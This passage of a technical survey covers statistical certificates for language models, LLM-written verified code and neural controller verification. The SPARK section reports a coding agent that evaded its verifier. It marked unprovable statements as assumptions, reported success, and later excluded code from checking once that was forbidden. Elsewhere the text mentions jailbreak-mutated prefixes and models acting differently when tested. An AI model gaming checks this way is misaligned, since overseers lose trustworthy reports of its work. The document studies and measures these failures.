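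One of their distributions uses the pattern "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?" To make a prompt, the program picks a random drug and two diseases that have these relations in PrimeKG. It might pick propranolol, with high blood pressure as B and asthma as A. It then chooses one of several wordings for the question and random synonyms for the names, and collects the graph's text about all three entities. The harder version also adds text about distractors (related entities that are not the answer) and shuffles the passages. The prompt ends with a list of possible answers, only one of which is correct, so a string match is enough to check the reply.

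Chaudhary, Jain and Singh wrote nine such patterns for PrimeKG. For Wikidata5m they made 50 distributions, each starting from a fixed entity and following a random chain of relations through up to five entities. They drew 250 prompts from each distribution and computed 95% confidence intervals. Each certificate took 10 to 20 minutes. For comparison, they tested each model on 50 fixed questions per distribution, with no distractors or shuffling. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the distributions. The ranges show the average lower and upper limits.

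| Model | Wikidata5m, fixed questions | Wikidata5m, random | Wikidata5m, random with distractors | PrimeKG, random with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% | 85–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81% | 72–83% | 43–56% | 89–96% |
| Phi-3, 14B | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 61% | 50–63% | 33–45% | 84–92% |
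| Llama 3.2, 1B | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% | 39–52% |

Distractors and shuffling lowered every model's results on Wikidata5m, but the scores on fixed questions all lie inside the intervals for random questions without distractors. The fixed test was therefore accurate for easy prompts, and the drop comes from asking harder ones. A fixed set of 250 questions with distractors would also have shown the drop.

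Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) describe the results in the later version of this work, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, as the first formal ranking of these models. They rank one model above another when the first model's lower limit exceeds the second's upper limit. On Wikidata5m, GPT-4o ranks above Phi-3, but the data do not separate GPT-4o from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so two or three of the 50 certificates in each Wikidata5m average could be wrong.

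### Prompts that differ only in a demographic group

LLMCert-B applies the method to bias. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, give the model two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as men or women, and compare the replies. The sampler therefore draws pairs of prompts instead of single ones.

The random part is a prefix that the program places before both prompts. It comes from one of three distributions:

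- random tokens from the model's vocabulary
- a known jailbreak (a text written to defeat safety training), mixed with instructions from other jailbreaks and with some tokens replaced at random
- the embedding of a known jailbreak with random noise added, which is possible only for models with public weights

The researchers used 250 unfinished sentences about professions to test gender bias and 48 stereotypes to test racial bias. For each sentence or stereotype, they drew 50 prefixes from each distribution.

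Without a prefix, Mistral-7B gave unbiased replies to the profession sentences every time. With the mixed jailbreaks, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased reply were 22% and 42%. The original jailbreak had already exposed this weakness by cutting the share of unbiased replies to 41%. Testing a distribution of jailbreaks added more for GPT-4, which was unbiased in 99.9% of tests with the original jailbreak but had bounds of 80% and 96% with the mixed versions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bounds with the mixed jailbreaks were 92% and 100%.

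That last result is almost the best the experiment could give, because even if all 50 samples pass, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval is 0.025^(1/50), or 93%. The certificates therefore cannot distinguish a model that shows bias once in 100 prompts from one that never does. Some models also passed by refusing to answer, which Chaudhary and colleagues accept as a defence but consider less useful than a neutral reply.

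### A language for writing distributions

Each of these certifiers began as a separate program, and a small change to the property could mean rewriting the program. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a programming language for writing them. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes and links carry text. It picks a random part of the graph, turns that part into a prompt with a template, runs the model and passes the verdicts to a certifier such as Clopper–Pearson. The draws are independent by design, so the user does not have to check independence by hand.

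For questions about a text, the graph is a knowledge graph. For conversations, each node is a harmful question, and links join questions with similar meanings. A random path is then a conversation that approaches the same subject from several sides, and the specification is that no reply along the path is harmful.

Lumos also presents the first specifications for models that advise a self-driving car from images. It certifies that, for right turns in the rain, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gives a safe reply with a probability of at most 10%. The samples also include specific failures, such as another model, LLaVA, advising the car to drive ahead despite a barrier close to it. A certificate of failure is more convincing than a certificate of safety because anyone can inspect the failed cases.

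Chaudhary and colleagues argue that language models have to be certified statistically, as black boxes. Methods that analyse the weights lose too much precision on large models, cannot run on models whose weights are secret, and must be adapted to every new architecture. Almost every model also fails on some prompt, so a yes-or-no guarantee would be false for nearly all of them, and only a probability can tell them apart. They conclude that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for real systems. That conclusion is too strong, because Lumos itself can call BEAVER, whose bounds for a single prompt hold with certainty.

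### Exact bounds inside a random sample

An ordinary certificate uses one random reply per prompt, so it combines the randomness in which prompts are drawn with the randomness in the model's replies. A failure rate of 10% could mean that every prompt fails one time in ten, or that one prompt in ten always fails. The second case is worse for the users who send those prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on three tasks. For each task, they built a distribution of prompts by pairing base requests with adversarial system prompts, which are hidden instructions that encourage violations. Their main tests use 300 prompts per task, drawn at random from these distributions. When BEAVER labels a prompt risky, the prompt's violation probability is certain to be above 10%. Only the inference from the 300 prompts to the whole distribution is statistical.

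For example, BEAVER proved 145 of the 300 email prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B. This gives Clopper–Pearson limits of 42.6% and 54.1% for the share of prompts that BEAVER can prove risky. Prompts it could not decide count as not risky, although some may be, so only the lower limit also applies to the true share of risky prompts.

For all five models, at least 42% of the email prompts in the distribution are risky. The intervals overlap, so the data do not show which model leaks least. The paper's introduction extends the 42% figure to all three tasks, but its results do not support this. For insecure code, the lower limit is 27% for the best model and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxic text, it ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to as much as 90% for the weakest models. In a related result for the email task, Lumos reports a probability of at least 24% that Qwen3-4B reveals a private address under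 adversarial prompts.

These distributions are small. The email task has 50 base requests with 100 to 200 system prompts for each, or at most 10,000 prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 300 prompts in under 25 minutes by running 32 at a time, so checking all 10,000 would take about 14 hours. A developer who did this would not need a confidence interval. Sampling becomes necessary only for distributions far larger than those in the experiment.

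### Certifying the judge

All these certificates depend on a judge, which can be wrong. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of guardrail models, which are language models that label replies as safe or unsafe. The paper assumes that the replies come from one fixed model with fixed settings and a fixed distribution of prompts.

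The simplest way to bound a judge's error rate is to test it on labelled examples that it has not seen and apply Clopper–Pearson. Lamb and colleagues want to use every labelled example for training as well. The error on training examples is usually too low, because training can fit them by luck. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this by charging for complexity. In one equivalent form, their bound states that, with probability at least 1 − β,

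kl(r̂, r) ≤ (K + ln((2 + √(2n))/β)) / n,

where r̂ is the judge's error rate on its n training examples and r is its true error rate. The function kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is 0 when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. K is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to write down what training changed. If that description is 80 bits long, there are at most 2⁸⁰ judges that training could have produced, which leaves little room to fit the examples by luck.

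The researchers therefore looked for very small changes to existing guardrail models. They trained an adaptor, a set of adjustments to otherwise frozen weights. Ordinary LoRA adaptors took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest dataset. Their version, LoRA-GT, learns only a few numbers per layer, rounds them coarsely and uses one scale for all of them. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, it can take as few as 80 bits.

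The experiments covered five guardrail models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets. The bounds for ordinary LoRA were never informative. LoRA-GT gave the tightest bound in every case. On BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 labelled replies, it certified error rates of at most 17 to 23%, depending on the model. The small adaptors' error rates on test examples were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of ordinary LoRA.

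The penalty for complexity is larger when there are fewer labels. Suppose an 80-bit adaptor errs on 10% of its training examples. The formula bounds its true error rate at about 10.7% with the 300,567 examples in BeaverTails, but at 27% with 792 examples, the size of the smallest dataset. If the developer instead trained on half of those 792 and the judge erred on 10% of the rest, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be 13%. Lamb and colleagues accept that held-out data can certify a finished judge, but they object that it uses up scarce labels and does not explain why some judges generalise better than others. The lack of an explanation is a good reason to study these bounds. The objection about labels is weak if halving the training data does little harm, which is plausible for a model that is already a capable judge.

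Either kind of bound helps fill a gap in proofs that rely on an oracle, because the probability that the judge misses a harmful reply cannot exceed its total error rate. If a certificate limits flagged replies to 1% and the judge errs at most 17% of the time, then at most 18% of replies are harmful. The judge's error accounts for 17 of those 18 points, so drawing more prompts would barely lower the bound. The calculation assumes that the human labels are correct.

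### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the chosen distribution of prompts, D. A model certified on questions about drugs and diseases may fail on questions about doses, or on the same questions with spelling mistakes. The certificate extends to prompts in actual use only if no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as under D, for some known c. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the certified limit, so a limit of 1% and c = 5 give 5%. But nobody knows c for a public chatbot, and c is infinite if users send even one prompt that D cannot produce.

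Chaudhary and colleagues reply that the distribution is meant to change. A Lumos user can edit the program when new threats appear or the distribution no longer resembles real use, then rerun the certifier. This is a fair answer for a company that can sample its own traffic, but it is less helpful before a release, when that traffic does not exist yet.

An attacker is the extreme case because they choose prompts instead of drawing them at random. If 1% of 10,000 equally likely prompts always fail, the attacker needs only one of those 100. In the condition above, c is then 10,000, which makes the 1% limit useless. LLMCert-B includes jailbreak prefixes in its distributions, but Chaudhary and colleagues state that their specifications describe average behaviour, since the prefixes are not proven to be the worst possible. A high failure rate in their certificates is therefore strong evidence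 that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it is secure. Erase-and-check, by contrast, covers every added string up to a fixed length, although it protects only against that kind of attack.

Sampling is also likely to miss rare failures. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 250 prompts has only a 22% chance of including a failure, and a sample of 50 has a 5% chance. The certificate remains correct because its upper limit allows for unseen failures. But a limit of 1%, obtained from 299 samples without a failure, is compatible with 10,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million prompts a day. BEAVER can find improbable replies to the prompts it examines, but not rare prompts that the sampler never draws.

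Drawing more samples does not reduce the judge's error rate. In LLMCert-B, the bias detector agreed with human judgment in 76% of cases. An interval of 92 to 100% is therefore for the share of replies that the detector would call unbiased, and the share that people would call unbiased could lie outside it. Chaudhary and colleagues leave the choice of detector to the user because people disagree about what counts as bias. String matching on multiple-choice answers, as in LLMCert-C, avoids most of this problem but limits the method to questions with a known answer.

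A model that recognises tests may also act differently in use, in which case the certified rate would describe only its behaviour under test.

### Certificates and benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and researchers often report the score with an error bar. The usual bar relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. For n questions and an observed failure rate q, the 95% bar extends 1.96√(q(1 − q)/n) to each side of q. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works with thousands of questions but not with small, specialised tests. If a model passes all 50 questions, q is 0 and the bar has zero length, which would mean that the model never fails. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the same result runs from 0 to 7%.

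The difference between the usual error bar and the Clopper–Pearson interval almost disappears with more data. For 125 failures in 250 samples, the usual error bar extends 6.2 percentage points to each side and the Clopper–Pearson interval about 6.4. A benchmark can also report the Clopper–Pearson interval, so the formula does not distinguish a certificate from a benchmark result.

The more important difference between a certificate and a benchmark is the source of the questions. Benchmark developers usually collect questions by hand or from existing sources, so it is unclear which larger set of questions the error bar describes. For a certificate, the sampler defines that set, and anyone can read, criticise and rerun the sampler's code. Fresh random questions also make it less likely that a model saw the test during training, which Chaudhary, Jain and Singh give as a main reason to avoid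 fixed test sets. This protection is only partial for Wikidata5m, since models train on the Wikipedia text behind it.

A benchmark that drew its questions at random from a published sampler and reported an exact confidence interval for the score would give the same mathematical guarantee as a statistical certificate. A verifier that proves a property for every input in a set rules out failures in that set, but a statistical certificate with an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate allows one prompt in 100 to fail.

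## Verifying code written by language models

Some researchers verify a language model's output instead of the model itself, and most of them have chosen programs. A program is much easier to verify than a chat reply because programming languages can have formal semantics, which are exact rules for what every statement does. A tool can translate a program and its specification into logical formulas and try to prove that the program meets the specification on every input. The proof does not depend on the size or weights of the model that wrote the program.

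Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because a proof checker will reject the proof if it is wrong. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be hard. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* calls such a checker a "proof oracle". Unlike a toxicity classifier, it makes no mistakes about whether a program meets its specification, unless it has a bug.

Most of this work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus adds verification to part of Rust. Both check code by passing logical formulas to an automatic solver. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author writes the proof and a small program called the kernel checks it.

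### The generate-and-check loop

A Dafny specification consists mainly of preconditions, which state what a function may assume about its inputs, and postconditions, which state what must be true of its result. For a function that returns the largest entry m of a non-empty list a, the postconditions are:

- m ≥ a[k] for every position k
- m = a[k] for at least one position k

The model might write a loop that reads the list from left to right and stores the largest entry so far in m. To prove that this works for lists of any length, the model must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each pass. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the entries read so far. When the loop ends, it has read every entry, so both postconditions follow.

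Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, automate the process in four steps:

1. Give the model the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. Put the model's text into the gaps and search it for known tricks, such as a command to accept a statement without proof.
3. Run the checker on the complete file.
4. If step 2 or 3 finds a problem, send the error messages to the model and try again, usually up to five attempts in all.

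A program that passes can still be wrong if the specification is too weak. If the author forgets the second postcondition, a program that adds up the absolute values of the entries meets the specification, because this sum is at least as large as any entry. For the list [5, 3, 7] it returns 15, and the checker correctly accepts it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even weaker specification for the same task, which only requires the result not to be negative, so a program that always returns 0 meets it.

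An agent can also use existing verifiers. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz describe instructions that let coding agents find and run more than 60 program verifiers. In one example, they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify that a C program handles memory safely. Without the instructions, it ran the program with error detection switched on, traced the code by hand and concluded that it was safe, although these checks did not cover every possible run. With the instructions, it chose a verifier that specialises in linked lists, which proved the program safe for all runs.

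### Comparing code, specification and description

A developer can look for weak specifications by stating the same requirement in several forms and comparing them. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-4 and Dafny. Clark Barrett co-authored both *Clover* and the neural network verifier Reluplex.

Clover takes each function in three forms: the code, the formal specification and a short description in English. It checks every pair of forms in both directions, for a total of six checks. In one check, Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 writes one form from another, and Clover compares the result with the original version of that form. Two specifications match if Dafny can prove them equivalent, two programs match if their outputs agree on five inputs, and two descriptions match if GPT-4 judges that they mean the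 same.

These checks should catch the missing postcondition in the example above. GPT-4 would probably write both postconditions from the description "returns the largest entry", and Dafny could not prove the pair equivalent to the example's single postcondition.

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 correct programs of textbook difficulty and made four incorrect versions of each, for example by weakening the specification or changing the description. Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs (75%) with one try per check and 52 (87%) with ten. It rejected all 240 incorrect versions, which Dafny alone would have accepted because the code in each still met the specification. In an existing collection of human-translated programs, Clover accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs it could handle and rejected six that turned out to contain errors.

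These results are good evidence that Clover filters out simple mistakes, but passing its checks does not prove that the specification matches what the user wants. GPT-4 does all the rewriting, so if it misinterprets a description the same way every time, all three forms could be consistent with each other and still express the wrong requirement. GPT-4 also often failed to detect when one description left out details that another contained. The test programs were single functions with one correct output for each input, so the results may not apply to larger programs.

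### How often models succeed

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published a baseline benchmark for "vericoding", their term for generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, and typical solutions have fewer than 100 lines. They tested nine models, and their headline rates count a task as solved if any of the nine solved it, so a developer using a single model should expect a lower rate.

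| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Models did better when they were given the program and only had to supply the missing parts of the proof. On DafnyBench, a collection of 782 such tasks, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 tests.

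Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were poorly translated from another language. Roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions were therefore proved correct against a specification that did not match the original task.

Writing proofs has since become easier to automate. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code can write complete proofs in Coq, another proof assistant, and gets better results than specialised proof-writing systems. Newer benchmarks suggest that writing the specification is at least as large an obstacle as writing the proof.

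*VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, gives agents a Python program and asks for a Lean version, theorems that state what it should do, and proofs of those theorems. Across 452 tasks, OpenAI's Codex scored 0.42 out of 1, Claude Code 0.36 and Leanstral-v2 0.23. The score is a geometric mean of five factors, so a low value for any one lowers the score. Two of the five measure the quality of the benchmark's own reference solutions. A fuller version of the paper, *VeriBench* (2026), gives the scores without these two as 0.29, 0.22 and 0.10.

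The main weakness was the content of the theorems. Every file from Codex and Claude Code passed Lean's type check, but their theorems covered only about a tenth of what the reference theorems did. At that coverage, even an agent that proved all of its theorems would score at most about 0.47 on the three remaining factors. A language model estimated the coverage, and its ratings correlated at 0.70 with those of human raters. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but rating errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

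*SWE-Proof* (2026) found the same problem in repairs to real software. It adds formal specifications to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of reported bugs and requests from Python projects, and to the Python tasks in a related set. The hidden tests that normally decide whether a repair is correct missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught. Agents resolved many more tasks when they received a correct specification. Specifications they wrote themselves did not help, because they left out part of the required behaviour.

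Vempaty and colleagues published the newest scores in November 2026. These are much lower because the models had to write a complete verified program. On 687 Rust programming puzzles from the VeriContest benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 1.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.5% of the time. The team's own system, VCG, reached 7.8% by dividing the work among several Opus 4.7 agents. VCG had more chances to repair its errors, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the methods. Both models have successors, so current rates may be higher.

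### Defects that passed the proof

A verifier can accept most programs while proving very little about what they compute. Vempaty and colleagues also used Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method, in which the model writes a program in Dafny before translating it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. For programs without a postcondition, Dafny proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about the result. VCG requires every program to have a postcondition linked to the specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark.

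Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports similar failures in larger software. He supervised coding agents at the German security company secunet as they wrote encryption and network software in SPARK, a verifiable part of the language Ada. The verifier proved 49,280 statements about some 78,000 lines of code, including a human-written component. For most modules, the proofs only rule out run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array. For a few, including the AES encryption code, they also show that the result is correct.

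One defect was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The code packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. It passed every proof and the standard tests for the smallest version, but tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

Another was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The standard computes each session key as

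HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID),

where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. The agent's code swapped H and X. Again every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange between the two computers, which does not use these keys. The first encrypted message then failed when Philipp tested the code against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. No statement in the specification said how to derive the key, so the verifier had nothing to check.

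The agent also evaded the verifier. In another encryption module, it marked statements it could not prove as assumptions and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp added an instruction forbidding this. The agent later excluded code from verification instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work, because some code, such as network connection handling, has to be excluded. A checker therefore removes the need to trust the model only if the model cannot choose what the checker examines. Bursuc and colleagues come closer to meeting this condition by fixing the specification in advance and rejecting known tricks.

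Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human working time by a factor of 20 to 40. This estimate rests on a single comparison, in which a junior developer needed six weeks for a similar version of FrodoKEM and Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents. The guarantees depend on an unverified compiler and do not cover secrets leaked through the time a calculation takes.

### Language models that write verifiers

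Most of the work on verified code comes from outside neural network verification. Beyer and colleagues are program verification researchers, and Philipp applies that field's tools in industry. The vericoding team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Beneficial AI Foundation. One of its members, the physicist Max Tegmark, wants to avoid deploying neural networks where possible. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes extracting what a network has learned into verified code and running the code instead. This would remove the need to verify the network, but only for tasks that somebody can specify.

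Neural network verification researchers have used language models to build their own tools. A verifier based on bound propagation needs a rule for every operation in a network, such as the planes that bound a product in attention. Experts usually derive these rules by hand and must prove each one sound for every possible input range. In *SAIL* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026), a language model proposes the rules. A separate checker, ProveSound, uses an automatic solver to either prove that a rule is sound for all ranges or return a counterexample.

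Suppose the model generates a rule that says the output of a ReLU always lies in [0, 1]. This is true for inputs up to 1, but for inputs in [1, 3] the output can reach 3, which is 2 above the limit. Sail scores each unsound rule by its worst violation and sends the rule with the lowest score back to the model, together with the counterexample. This gives the model more information than just reporting that the rule is wrong. Sail estimates the score from samples, but this can't let an unsound rule through, because Sail accepts only rules that ProveSound verifies.

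If the model runs out of attempts, Sail returns a simple hand-written rule or a trivially sound one, such as the range from −∞ to ∞. This never happened in the experiments. The rules Sail found for common operations were about as precise as those written by experts.

It also found a rule for HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. The rule is for DeepPoly, a linear relaxation method similar to CROWN, and Gu and colleagues knew of no published version that was sound. They used Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. An earlier version of the paper, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025), describes how a second model corrects syntax errors in a rule, such as "&&" where the rule language requires "and". The proof covers the rule but not the compiler that turns it into a running program.

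Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a complete neural network verifier, in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines known methods, including zonotopes and the tuned slopes of α-CROWN, with a fast branch-and-bound solver that may be new. Vibecheck came second among 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition, with 2,278.6 points. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on a long series of research papers and scored 2,344.0. The gap of 65.4 points is less than the 100 points that the best tool receives on each benchmark.

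This result is strong evidence that a coding agent can turn years of published research into a competitive tool, but weaker evidence that people without expertise could do the same, because Bak's team had already built a verifier, nnenum.

### Competition scores and soundness

A high score does not prove that a verifier is sound. For each problem, a tool receives 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and receives nothing if it gives no answer. Guessing that a property holds therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The penalty is a strong incentive to avoid errors, but it works only if the organisers can detect them.

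When a tool reports that a property is false, it has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network on it. A tool that reports it has proved a property does not have to supply the proof. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count such a report as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, an incorrect report of a proof earns the full 10 points.

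The entry SobolBox shows this weakness. It samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of these outputs violates it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", but they earn as many points as real proofs unless someone refutes them.

The competition includes a benchmark called SoundnessBench, with 60 problems designed to test the verifiers. Since 2026, the organisers have required a counterexample to violate the property exactly before they use it to refute another tool's answer. Previously, a small numerical tolerance could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. The new rule makes the scoring fairer, but an error that no tool exposes still goes unpenalised.

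Vibecheck's score is therefore evidence that it rarely makes mistakes that other tools can detect. A wrong formula that matters only for unusual networks could go undetected. This is also true of human-written verifiers, because the competition does not require proof that any tool's code is correct. Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that their rules are correct, but only for one component of a verifier.

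### Certificates for the software around a model

A chatbot or agent also contains ordinary software that retrieves documents, calculates scores and carries out actions. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) proposes verifying this software and treating the model as an untrusted source of suggestions. Each certificate is a proof, checked by Lean, that one step meets its specification, and it names every assumption the proof depends on.

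For an agent, the specification consists of preconditions and postconditions for each action. The model may propose deleting a file, for example, but the software deletes it only if Lean confirms that the preconditions hold. In a test on an isolated file system, this check blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions. Koomullil had set a target of 95% in advance, and attributes the shortfall to incomplete preconditions. The proofs were correct for those preconditions, so the specification was again too weak.

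Another certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. The software breaks an answer into separate claims, adds up the weights of the claims that the documents contradict, and withholds the answer if the total is too high. In a test with questions based on Wikipedia, it caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. But a language-processing model decides whether a document contradicts a claim, and Lean checks only the calculation that follows. If that model misses a contradiction, the software can issue a valid certificate for a false answer.

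## Verifying neural controllers and perception networks

Part of the field works on problems that don't involve text, such as verifying controllers. A controller is a program that reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses the next action, such as a motor torque. Existing verifiers work well on neural network controllers. These often have only a handful of inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into smaller pieces, which is infeasible for an image or a list of embeddings. Cutting two inputs into 100 pieces each gives 10,000 cases, and a single GPU can bound tens of thousands of cases at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The networks are also small, and the specifications come from physics. "The car keeps a safe distance" is an inequality between numbers, so applying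 it requires no oracle.

This work partly continues older research rather than responding to language models. The ACAS Xu proofs date from 2017, and other researchers were using solvers to check neural controllers by 2019. It does share mathematics with the work on language models, since McCormick planes bound both the product of a query and a key and the product of a speed and the sine of an angle.

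### Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually want a controller to bring a system to a target state and keep it there. A Lyapunov function V proves this. It assigns a number to every state, is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where x is the current state and x′ the next one. If V keeps shrinking towards 0, the state must approach the target.

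Take a system with one number as its state and the rule x′ = x + π(x), where π is the neural controller and the target is 0. Suppose a verifier proves, for every x in [−1, 1], that

|π(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.1|x|.

The controller removes between 40% and 60% of the distance to the target at each step. The next state is x′ = 0.5x + (π(x) + 0.5x). The first term has size 0.5|x| and the second at most 0.1|x|, so |x′| ≤ 0.6|x|, and V = x² falls to at most 0.36 of its previous value. The new state is still in [−1, 1], so the same bound applies at the next step. After ten steps from x = 1, the state is within 0.0061 of the target.

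The proof is hardest near the target. At x = 0 the inequality requires π(0) to be exactly 0, so even a slightly loose bound fails. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) subtracted the network's output at the target, which makes π(0) exactly 0. They also made α,β-CROWN favour splits at the target. For systems that change continuously, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove that the system enters this region and stays there, which is slightly weaker than proving that it converges to the target.

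A controller rarely works from every starting state, so the verifier also has to find out where it does. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, while the states from which a controller succeeds usually form a curved shape. Yang and colleagues therefore pick a box B and a threshold ρ and ask the verifier to prove, for every x in B, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B.

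Any state that starts with V below ρ then stays in the box with V below ρ, so it converges to the target. The verifier treats the physics, the controller and V as one large function and bounds it like any other network. Repeating the query with different values of ρ gives the largest one the verifier can prove.

Earlier methods required V to shrink throughout B and then kept only the largest region of the form V < ρ that fitted inside B. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the state consists of two numbers, both shrink by 10% per step, B is the square [−1, 1]² and V is the squared distance from the centre. The older approach certifies only the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area, while the new query certifies the whole square.

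### Controllers with a stability proof

Yang and colleagues trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. A fast numerical search looks for states that violate the Lyapunov condition, and the networks learn from them. The verifier runs only after training, which avoids the slow solver calls that earlier methods made throughout.

Verification took 33 seconds for an inverted pendulum and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor could not be verified with the older condition, because the search kept finding violations however long training continued. Two further systems had only partial sensor data, so a second network estimated the full state. Proofs took 94 seconds for a pendulum that measures only its angle and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor with six lidar beams. Yang and colleagues describe these as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers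 of this kind. The largest problem had eight dimensions, because the proof must also account for errors in the estimated state.

They also re-verified controllers from an earlier project that used mixed-integer programming, an exact but generally slower method. Their verifier took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a pole balanced on a cart, but was slightly slower for a simple pendulum. For a small aircraft model, they found that the earlier code had skipped part of the box, and the corrected code could not complete the proof.

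Training affects verification time as much as the choice of verifier does. As with classifiers, a developer can train the networks directly on the verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) also adjusts the box of states during training. It simulates the system from sampled states, keeps the runs that converge, and resizes the box to cover the farthest states those runs reach.

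### Barrier functions

A barrier function proves that a system never enters a forbidden region, whether or not it settles anywhere. It is a function h that is negative at every forbidden state and satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes over time and α is a positive constant. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall, h equals d, and α is 1 per second. The condition limits the robot's approach to 10 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres and to 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre. Starting from d₀, the distance after t seconds is at least d₀e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches 0.

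For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as h. The verifier then has to prove that h is negative at every forbidden state and that the condition on ḣ holds wherever h is not negative. Computing ḣ requires the network's derivatives, so bounds on the network's output are not enough.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extended linear relaxation to these derivatives. They approximate the physics with linear functions plus a proven error term and bound the products with McCormick planes. The program divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. If the bounds can neither prove nor disprove the condition on a piece, the program splits that piece along its longest edge.

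They tested six systems with two to four state variables on a computer with a modest graphics card. The table compares their method with dReal, a general solver that works with the exact non-linear formulas. Each row is one system, and the first column gives the number of units in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Time | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
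| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
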